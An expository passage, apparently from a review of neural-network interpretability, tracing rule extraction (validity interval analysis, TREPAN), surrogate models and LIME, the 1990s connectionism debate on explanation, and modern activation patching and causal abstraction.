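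Thrun tested the method on a network that used the angles of a robot arm's five joints to calculate the position of the arm's tip. The arm stood on a table, so joint positions that would make the tip hit the table were unsafe. The network had five hidden units and was trained on 8,192 examples.

To find rules, Thrun picked a random joint position that no earlier rule covered, widened the range of each angle a little at a time, and kept each change only if validity interval analysis could prove the wider rule. One rule started from angles of 30, 80, 20, 60 and −20 degrees. It ended up requiring only that the second angle be at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees. This rule alone covered 17.1% of all joint positions, but most rules covered far less:

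| Rules extracted | Average share covered by each rule | Share covered by all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half the space on average, which does not fit these figures. Whichever is right, the rules overlap heavily and coverage grows slowly. Rules that start far from the boundary between safe and unsafe positions can be broad, but those near it must be narrow. A set of ranges describes a box, and no finite number of boxes can exactly fill a region with a curved edge. This problem would remain even if the algorithm could prove every true rule.

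Thrun reports better results on the MONK's problems, a set of artificial classification tasks. There the method recovered compact descriptions of the target concepts from networks whose weights were already published. Its main practical drawback was that it was slow, because every test requires many runs of linear programming. Thrun also wrote that "neural networks are their own best description", and doubted that compact, accurate rules exist for every network.

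### Limits that no algorithm avoids

Some of the difficulty lies in the problem itself, because proving a rule means showing that no input breaks it. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that checking this is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Roughly, checking a rule is as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true.

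The proof turns any such formula into a network. Some hidden units stand for the formula's variables and their negations, and others for its clauses. The output reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The rule "the output is always below 1" therefore holds exactly when no values of the variables make the formula true. A fast way to check rules would also be a fast way to solve this logic problem, and no fast way to solve it is known. Wurm proves the same for M-of-N rules, and for networks whose units are either on or off.

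One exact method for ReLU networks considers every combination of active and inactive hidden units, because the network is linear within each combination. With 30 hidden units, there are about a billion combinations. Validity interval analysis avoids this search by keeping only a range for each unit, but it leaves some rules undecided.

According to Zhou, Mostefa Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is learning rules directly from data. A problem is NP-hard if a fast general solution to it would also solve a large class of notoriously difficult problems. Training a network first therefore does not remove the difficulty of finding rules. These results concern the worst case, and rules may be much easier to extract from particular networks.

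Golea then co-wrote two assessments of the field with Tickle and others. In *The truth is in there*, Tickle, Golea and colleagues (1997) called for research into what limits rule extraction. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) extended the 1995 classification of methods to recurrent networks and other forms of explanation. They also called for a consistent theory to replace "a disparate collection of empirical results".

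### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, gave up proof to get short descriptions. Their program, TREPAN, builds a decision tree, which classifies an input by passing it through a series of two-way tests. The program learns the tree from the network's outputs, much as later researchers learned finite-state machines by querying recurrent networks.

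TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers. It then decides where to add a test. For each end point n of the unfinished tree, it calculates

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is how often the tree agrees with the network on those inputs. Suppose that 40% of inputs arrive at one end point, with 90% agreement, and 10% arrive at another, with 50% agreement. The priorities are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN expands the smaller branch first, because it accounts for more of the disagreement.

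To choose a test, the program first finds the single condition that best separates the network's answers. It then tries to improve on this by adding conditions one at a time to form an M-of-N rule. For example, it can move from "A" to "at least 1 of A and B" or "at least 2 of A and B".

Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data as a tree grows. If 270 patients divide evenly at four successive tests, only about 17 remain in each branch. TREPAN can generate more cases and use the network to classify them. It draws each feature's value from the distribution of that feature in the training data, subject to the earlier tests on that branch. In the main experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each new test. A branch ended when TREPAN estimated with high confidence that the network gave the same answer to at least 95% of the cases there. Each tree could have at most 15 tests.

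TREPAN queries the network about individual cases, whereas an earlier program by Craven and Shavlik checked whether a whole region belonged to one class. Craven explains that checking a region is equivalent to testing a rule. For a network with hidden units, this would require something like validity interval analysis, which is slower and may confirm only narrow regions.

### Accuracy, fidelity and size

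Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with two programs that learned trees directly from the data. C4.5, which was widely used, tests one feature at a time, while ID2-of-3 uses M-of-N tests. The four tasks were to diagnose heart disease in 303 patients, recognise promoters in 468 DNA sequences, find protein-coding regions in 20,000 DNA sequences, and identify the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes. The percentages are for test cases:

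| Task | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.0 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 84.4 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 90.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| Votes | 89.2 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the trees learned from data on every task, and the difference was significant on every task except promoters. The networks had evidently learned something that the other programs did not, and TREPAN's trees kept part of it.

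The fidelity figures need a baseline, because two accurate classifiers will often agree whatever their methods. If the promoter tree and the network made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on about 81% of cases, so the tree's fidelity of 85.7% is only slightly higher. For heart disease, the same baseline is about 72%, and the tree's fidelity of 94.1% is far above it. Craven and Shavlik did not report the fidelity of the C4.5 trees to the networks, which would have been a useful comparison.

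They measured the size of each tree by its number of tests and, in brackets, the total number of conditions in those tests:

| Task | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 (17.5) | 15.7 (48.8) | 11.8 (20.8) |
| Promoters | 11.2 (11.2) | 12.6 (47.5) | 9.2 (23.8) |
| Protein coding | 155.0 (155.0) | 66.0 (455.3) | 10.0 (36.0) |
| Votes | 20.1 (20.1) | 19.2 (77.3) | 11.2 (20.8) |

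TREPAN's trees were limited to 15 tests, so they were bound to be small. More notably, a tree with ten tests predicted protein-coding regions more accurately than one with 155.

Craven later allowed up to 31 tests per tree and considered at least 10,000 cases for each test. On six tasks, fidelity ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%. When predicting the stresses in NETtalk's 1,000 common words, the trees agreed with the network on 91.0% of test cases, but an improved version of ID2-of-3 was more accurate than TREPAN, 85.3% against 83.9%. Craven attributes this largely to the 31-test limit. For diagnosing faults on telephone lines, he used groups of 20 networks that voted on each answer. TREPAN could describe a whole group with one tree without being modified, and its fidelity was 89.3%. Its size advantage was less consistent than before, and on promoters its trees were larger than the others.

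### What a tree built from answers leaves out

TREPAN uses only a classifier's outputs, so it can be applied to almost any classifier, whatever its internal design, but its trees contain no information about internal parts. For example, the two XOR networks of Rumelhart and colleagues each had a single hidden unit, and these units detected opposite cases. Both networks produce the same outputs for all four inputs, so TREPAN would build the same tree from either if it used the same random choices. Even a tree with perfect fidelity could not show which mechanism a network used.

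This does not matter to someone who wants to predict a network's answers or check whether a lending system meets a policy, because they only need to know how the answers depend on the inputs. A rule proved by validity interval analysis is especially useful for such a check because it holds for every input in its range. But the rule describes only the network's behaviour, so it can classify a dangerous position as safe if the network has miscalculated the position of the robot's tip.

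A tree is less useful for an audit. The heart disease tree has 94.1% fidelity, so it disagrees with the network on about one patient in 17, and those patients may be the ones an auditor most needs to understand. TREPAN also concentrates on inputs like those in the training data, so high fidelity on ordinary cases is weak evidence of fidelity on unusual ones.

### Surrogates and distillation

Researchers now call a simple model that imitates a complex one a surrogate. El Mekkaoui and colleagues compare the older distinction, between closed-box methods and those that look inside a network, to the current one between model-agnostic and model-specific explanations. Model distillation also trains one model on another's outputs, but usually to reduce computation. The student is often another neural network, which may be no easier to interpret than its teacher.

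TREPAN uses only the class the network chooses, so it treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for that class as the same answer. Distillation often trains on the probabilities themselves, which preserve the difference.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested surrogates that were plain weighted sums of the inputs. The measure of fidelity was

λ = 1 − (mean squared difference between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's predictions)

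On medical insurance costs, the surrogate scored 0.92, where 1 means a perfect copy of the network. But it explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a weighted sum fitted directly to the data. Eshbaugh concludes that a faithful copy can miss what makes the network better than a simpler model.

The gap between 67% and 78% is surprisingly large, though. If all the models were fitted as well as possible and scored on the same data, the gap could come only from network errors that were weighted sums of the inputs. Those errors would account for 11 of the 13 percentage points the network left unexplained, and would be easy to correct. The result may therefore reflect how these models were fitted and tested.

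Eshbaugh also tested surrogates outside the range of the data used to fit them. A network and its surrogate learned to predict Californian house prices from areas in the middle 80% of incomes, where fidelity was about 0.65. Fidelity fell to 0.289 in the poorest 10% of areas but stayed at about 0.65 in the richest 10%, where the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. Part of the fall might come from the fidelity measure, λ, which drops when the network's predictions vary less, even if the surrogate's errors stay the same size.

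Many current explanations use local surrogates, which describe a model's behaviour near a single case. LIME, a well-known 2016 method, makes many altered versions of the case, collects the model's answers and fits a simple model to them. *ExplainReduce* (2025) looks for a small set of these surrogates that can together describe the whole model. It also measures instability, which is how badly each surrogate predicts the model's answers for the nearest neighbours of its case.

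Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found that a local surrogate can be least faithful close to the case it is meant to explain. Burger trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose 50 locations where the network was almost undecided, and trained a surrogate for each on 3,000 randomly shifted points. The surrogates' mean squared difference from the network's probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3. Compared with always guessing the average probability, the surrogates removed about 74% of the error overall and 26% near the chosen location.

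The random shifts help to explain this. They had a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, so only about 4% of the points fell within 0.3 of the centre, and the surrogate mostly fitted points farther away. The locations were also difficult because the network's output changes quickly near a boundary.

Altered cases may also be impossible in reality. When Burger added random noise to records from a US census data set, 72.86% of the new records broke a physical constraint, for example by containing a negative capital gain. Most people in such data have no capital gains or losses. Symmetrical noise makes each of these two zeros negative half the time, so about three-quarters of the altered records have at least one impossible value. When the noise preserved the correlations between features, the share was similar, at 73.20%. TREPAN drew values from the training data, which would avoid most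 impossible values, but it drew each feature separately and so could still produce unrealistic combinations.

In another test, on 250 people from the census data, Burger changed how LIME sampled the altered cases. The surrogates' feature weights changed, without comparable changes in how well the surrogates matched the model. Two surrogates can therefore match the model about equally well and still explain the same decision differently.

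## Whether these analyses explained how the networks worked

A cluster tree, a plot or a set of rules can describe a trained network accurately without explaining how it produces its answers. Psychologists and philosophers argued about this difference in the early 1990s, when many of them hoped that networks would explain human thought. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, distinguishes two versions of that hope. On a "modest" interpretation, a trained network does a task roughly as people do, and training is only a convenient way to set the weights. On a "developmentally realistic" interpretation, the training also resembles human learning. Both require knowing how the trained network does the task, so that its method can be compared with people's.

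### A working network and a theory

*Networks and Theories* (1991), by the psychologist Michael McCloskey, argues that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories. McCloskey's reasoning is roughly that a theory of reading has to identify which features of a mechanism produce the behaviour. A programmer who writes reading rules by hand must first state such a theory, and can then test it by running the program. Researchers who train a network choose the layout, the coding and the examples, but backpropagation sets the weights. They can therefore build a network that reads well without being able to say which of its features matter.

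McCloskey's main example was a network that Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland had trained in 1989 to read words aloud. According to Yap and Shirai (1994), in *On the Nature of Connectionist Conceptualizations and Connectionist Explanations*, McCloskey wanted to know which regularities and exceptions the network encodes, how its weights encode them, and how it applies the right knowledge to the "a" in "hate", in the exception "have" and in the made-up word "mave". Saying that knowledge is distributed and that similar words have similar patterns does not answer these questions.

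The 1989 network was poor at pronouncing made-up words, while a later version, built by David Plaut and McClelland in 1993, did well. Plaut and McClelland attributed the improvement to new connections that let the hidden and output units settle into stable patterns. But Andrews, in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, points out that they had also changed the coding. In the 1989 network, the same letter could activate different input units in different words. The 1993 network had a separate unit for each written or spoken element in each position. This change alone could account for the whole improvement. Nobody had yet systematically compared different codings in otherwise identical networks.

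Seidenberg (1993) replied in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* that connectionism can supply a few general principles that apply in many domains. According to Goldsmith (1998), Seidenberg borrowed Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive theories, which systematically describe experimental findings, and explanatory ones. On this view, McCloskey was asking for a descriptive theory. Seidenberg also thought researchers could already answer some of McCloskey's questions by examining hidden-unit patterns for different spellings and sounds.

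The general principles of distributed representation and learning by error correction cannot explain why only one of the 1989 and 1993 networks read made-up words well, because both networks used them. McCloskey proposed treating a network somewhat as a biologist treats an animal model, as a simpler system to study on the way to a theory. Under this approach, the main work is analyzing the trained network.

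### What a cluster label names

The philosopher Andy Clark also thought that explanation comes after training. In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, he discusses competence models, which describe the abstract structure of a solution without specifying one procedure. Traditionally, a theorist writes such a model first, then looks for a mechanism that could carry it out. According to Green's (1994) review of Clark's 1993 book *Associative Engines*, Clark reversed this order. Researchers first train a network on the task, then use cluster analysis and PCA to identify the abstract principles that describe its performance.

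In 1990 Clark called a fully interpreted cluster analysis the "nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory". *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* (Thornton, 1994) quotes this claim and disputes it. Thornton's evidence came from Steven Finch and Nick Chater, who had collected text from online discussion groups. For each common word, they counted which words appeared one or two places before and after it, then clustered the common words by these counts. They used no network, yet their groups closely resembled those in Elman's tree and were sometimes better. Thornton concluded that trees like Elman's mainly describe the text a network was trained on.

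That conclusion is partly right. Word counts alone can justify labelling a branch "noun", but a text contains many regularities, and a network may pick up some and miss others. Finch and Chater took the match as evidence that Elman's network had picked up these particular statistics. Their comparison helps to establish what the network computes but not how, because a table of word counts and a set of recurrent weights could produce the same categories in quite different ways.

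In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark thinks it unrealistic to expect regions of a single network's activation space to stand for everyday contents, such as a mouse eating sesame seeds. He draws on Paul and Patricia Churchland's distinction between translational and calibrational content. Translational content depends on mapping a whole system of representations onto a human language, whereas calibrational content requires only that a state reliably indicate something, as a certain height of red alcohol in a thermometer indicates 0°C.

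Calibration can justify labelling a cluster "food" if its patterns reliably occur with food words. But calibration alone cannot show whether anything in the network responds to those patterns, just as a thermometer's accuracy does not show whether its reading controls the heating.

Yap and Shirai defended Elman's analyses as explanations, arguing that clustering had revealed the categories his network encoded and that PCA had revealed how context altered each word's pattern. They added that the patterns have "causal properties", since each one constrains the next. But patterns do this in every recurrent network, trained or not, because the design feeds each pattern back in. An explanation needs to show which aspect of a pattern has which effect.

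A system might also use its categories in a stronger sense. Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that a mind must be able to turn knowledge embedded in one procedure into data that other procedures can use. Dennett (1993), in *Learning & Labeling*, welcomed this as a clear statement of what models of the mind still needed. Elman's network may use the difference between nouns and verbs to predict words, but it cannot apply that difference to another task.

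### Whether hidden units represent anything

Stephen Hanson and David Burr had started a related debate with *What connectionist models learn* (Hanson and Burr, 1990). They argued that the distinctive value of networks was that researchers could use them to study how learning and representation interact, rather than distributed representation itself. Their examples included NETtalk and PARSNIP, a network with 45 hidden units that learned to recognise strings of word classes from ordinary sentences.

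Suppes, in *Problems of extension, representation, and computational irreducibility*, objected that Hanson and Burr's idea of representation was too vague. He wanted a precise correspondence between structures, like that between a regular grammar and a finite-state machine that generates the same language. He also thought that the statistics they reported gave no real understanding of how the networks worked. Many features of a trained network might be accidents of one training run, in which case a theory of the training process would be more useful than a study of the result. NETtalk had already provided some evidence on this, since its weights differed from run to run but the cluster trees largely agreed.

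Suppes's gloomier suggestion was that large networks might be computationally irreducible, meaning that no description smaller than the network describes it accurately. He imagined networks two, five or ten orders of magnitude larger than NETtalk. Gemma-2-9B, which Levinson searched for belief states, has roughly half a million times as many weights as NETtalk, which puts it between five and ten orders of magnitude larger.

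Other replies had titles such as *Keeping representations at bay* and *Are connectionist models just statistical pattern classifiers?*, both in Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations*. Stich later raised similar questions about Clark's book, asking which parts of a network represent something, when hidden-unit patterns begin to represent it, given that they change gradually during training, and what it would mean for one of these patterns to misrepresent.

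In a 1997 article, William Ramsey argued that the standard reasons for treating hidden units and weights as representations are inadequate, and that connectionist accounts would lose nothing by dropping the idea. Tonneau, discussing Ramsey's later book, describes the underlying worry that representations are never strictly necessary to explain a physical system, since anyone can describe it in purely physical terms, and that almost anything counts as a representation if the standards are loose enough.

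In the XOR network, for example, we can predict every output from the weights and activations without knowing what the OR unit represents. Labeling the unit becomes useful if the label helps us predict what happens when we change the network's activations. If the unit represents "at least one input is on", then forcing it on during input 00 should make the rest of the network respond as though one input were on. The forced activation would also be a clear case of misrepresentation. Ramsey's challenge is therefore hard to answer from recorded activations alone, but an experiment like this could answer it.

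Some connectionists preferred explanations that depend less on labels. Van Gelder argued in *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation* that researchers can explain behaviour through points and trajectories in an abstract state space. This approach works especially well for Wiles and Elman's counting network, where the rates of contraction and expansion account for the lengths at which the network fails.

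### Four kinds of result

Much of the disagreement came from treating different achievements as one. The XOR network can separate them:

- Describing similarity: inputs 01 and 10 produce the same hidden-unit pattern.
- Locating information: an observer can tell from the first hidden unit whether any input is on.
- Locating an operation: the first hidden unit computes OR, and the output unit depends on the result.
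- Replacing the network with an equivalent: a table of four answers does the same job.

Bechtel and Richardson's strategy of decomposition and localization requires the third, along with an account of how the operations combine. Judged by that standard, the methods of the 1990s did unequally well:

| Method | Component operations | Parts they belong to | How the parts interact |
|---|---|---|---|
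| Cluster trees | None, only groups of similar patterns | None | Not shown |
| PCA of sentence paths | None, but kinds of information such as number | Directions in hidden-unit space | Only the order of the patterns |
| Fixed-point analysis | Counting up and counting down | Largely one hidden unit for each | Derived from the weights |
| Contributions | Support for or against an answer | Hidden units | Only their sum at the output |
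| Finite-state machines | Moves between states | Regions of hidden-unit space | Shown, if each region behaves as one state |
| M-of-N rules | Logical conditions | Individual units | Shown, as far as the rules are faithful |
| TREPAN | Tests on the inputs | None | Not shown |

Finite-state machines and M-of-N rules come closest to explaining how a network works internally, but each depends on an assumption that extraction does not check. A finite-state machine treats all the hidden-unit patterns in one region as interchangeable. Kolen's objection implies that swapping two of them will sometimes change the network's later outputs. M-of-N rules assume that units are either fully on or fully off.

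Few of these analyses changed a network's internal state and compared the effect with a prediction. Among the exceptions, Mozer and Smolensky removed units, Bullinaria damaged his reading network, and Wiles and Elman adjusted weights to make their network count further. But removing a unit is a crude change. If a hidden unit's activation always lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and its outgoing weight is 10, its normal variation changes the output unit's total input by at most 2. Removing the hidden unit changes that total by at least 7, which puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

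### Exchanging activations between inputs

Activation patching avoids this problem by using values that do occur. The analyst runs the network on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on a second input and replaces one activation with the saved value. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, the replaced part carries something that matters to the difference between them. A common measure of the effect is

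(patched output − original output) / (saved run's output − original output)

where each output is the total reaching the output unit. A value of 1 means that the replacement reproduces the whole difference, and 0 means that it has no effect.

In the XOR network, the total is −4.93 for input 00 and 4.87 for 01. Copying the OR unit's activation from 01 into the run on 00 raises the total to 4.93. This change is 1.01 times the difference between the two original totals. Copying the AND unit's activation instead lowers the total to −5.00, a change of −0.01 times that difference. The OR unit therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between the totals for these two inputs.

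The same idea fixes the size of the shift in the experiment that Elman did not run, which moves a pattern h along the second principal component, v₂ (of length 1). If h follows "boy who boys chase" and s follows "boys who boys chase", the new pattern is

h′ = h + ((s − h) · v₂) v₂

which gives the singular sentence the plural sentence's position on that component and leaves the other 69 components alone.

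Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, did something close to this with an LSTM language model. They trained probes to detect from the model's internal states whether the subject was singular or plural, then used the probes to correct those states during difficult sentences. The model became much more accurate at choosing the verb. The information the probes had found could therefore affect the model's choice of verb, which a plot of its states could not have established.

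Causal abstraction extends patching from testing one part of a network to testing a whole explanation of it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, start from a proposed algorithm and match each of its variables to a part of the network. They then replace a variable's value with its value from another input, and do the same to the matching part of the network. If the algorithm correctly describes the network, the two should give the same answer after every replacement.

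One possible algorithm is "P is A or B; Q is A and B; answer yes if P is true and Q is false", with P matched to the OR unit and Q to the AND unit. Each test replaces one unit's activation during a run on one input with its activation from a source input. With four original inputs, four source inputs and two units, there are 32 tests. One test copies the AND unit's activation from 11 into the run on 01. This makes P and Q both true, so the algorithm answers no. The network's total falls from 4.87 to −5.00, which also means no. The network gives the same answer as the algorithm in all 32 tests. Some tests turn the AND unit on and the OR unit off, a combination that no real input produces, so the algorithm has to predict more than the original four answers.

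### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching on the language model GPT-2 small. They gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the difference between the two logits averaged 3.56.

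They worked backwards from the output, replacing the signals between attention heads with those from altered sentences. Their explanation has three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to turn attention away from "John". A last group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. The proposed circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

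To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues set the heads outside it to their average activations. The remaining heads kept 87% of the original difference between the names' scores. This work is decomposition and localization in Bechtel and Richardson's sense, because the researchers proposed operations, assigned them to parts and traced how one part affects another.

Removal can mislead here, as it can with duplicated hidden units. When the researchers disabled the three main heads that copy the name, the difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads copied it instead.

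### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More than one explanation can pass such tests, as two more accounts of the XOR network show. In the first, the hidden layer counts how many inputs are on, and the output unit determines whether the count is exactly one. In the second, the hidden layer computes whether the inputs differ, and the output unit only passes on the result. The two accounts place the XOR decision in different layers.

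Both accounts treat the hidden layer as one component, so an analyst tests them by replacing the whole layer. After each replacement, the network gives the correct answer for the source input. Both accounts predict this, and each passes all 16 tests. Replacing the units separately could support the account with OR and AND, but it could not refute the other two, which make no predictions about separate units.

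In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions, which allowed them to list all the candidate explanations instead of stopping at the first that worked. One strategy was to find a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour and then interpret that part. The other was to start with an algorithm and search for the activations that implement it.

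Neither method gave a unique explanation. Different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable if the aim is to predict and control a network. If understanding requires a unique explanation, researchers need stricter criteria.

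*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) described a more serious weakness. When an algorithm's variable is spread over many units, the analyst needs a map that converts activations into a form in which the variable can be exchanged, then converts them back. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. In one experiment, they found a 100% match on the task with Mary and John even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

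This is possible because, if every input leaves a different pattern in the network, a flexible enough map can itself identify the input, calculate the algorithm's output and choose a pattern that produces it. Hewitt and Liang's control task had shown the same danger in probes that could memorise random tags. An intervention therefore needs an untrained baseline as much as a cluster tree does.

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner (2025) argue that interventions are more promising than behavioural tests or probes because they can reveal causal structure. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, treat how to divide a network into parts as an open problem that philosophy of science can help with. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and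 Jaburi (2025) propose a definition under which a mechanistic explanation must, among other things, trace causes inside the model and be falsifiable. Elman's cluster tree does not trace causes, so it does not meet this definition. Wiles and Elman's account of counting meets both requirements, since a network whose rates did not match but which still counted far beyond its training would have refuted it.

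### What later researchers knew of this work

Later researchers continued to refer to some of the older methods. The 2016 article that introduced LIME cites TREPAN, and Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav compared their extraction method with the one Omlin and Giles used. In 2016 Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg cited Elman in their study of how LSTMs handle verb agreement. In 2023 Chris Olah of Anthropic called distributed representation a classic idea in neuroscience and connectionism.

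The argument about explanation had less visible influence. Cambridge University Press lists one citation of Stanley Munsat's reply to Hanson and Burr (by Ramsey) and two of M. Pavel's reply (both by McCloskey). PhilArchive counts 23 citations of Ramsey's 1997 article. Such lists are incomplete, but these suggest that the replies circulated mainly among people already in the debate.

Two reviews help to explain why papers from 1990 were often overlooked. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Transparent AI*, survey more than 300 works on the inner structure of deep networks, a scope that favours recent research. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how researchers who studied language models split into two communities, one of which called its work "mechanistic". They distinguish several meanings of the word. The narrowest requires a causal claim, which would exclude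 most cluster analysis, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. Since this split divided groups working on similar models in the same years, it is not surprising that much older papers were overlooked too.

Later researchers arguably lost little by not building on this work. The early networks learned artificial languages or short word lists, and their designers usually knew the right answer in advance. Searching every combination of weights or dividing hidden-unit space into cells is infeasible for a model with billions of weights. The older work also has no close equivalent to sparse autoencoders or automatic descriptions of latents.

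The case is weaker for methods that do carry over. Attribution patching, a current shortcut, estimates the effect of replacing an activation h with h′ as

(h′ − h) × ∂E/∂h

where E is the error or another measure of the output. Setting h′ to zero gives −h × ∂E/∂h, which is exactly the relevance that Mozer and Smolensky calculated in 1988. Nor was computing power the obstacle to patching in small networks. Exchanging each of NETtalk's 80 hidden units between two inputs would have taken 80 partial runs of the network, far fewer than a single pass through its 1,000 training words.
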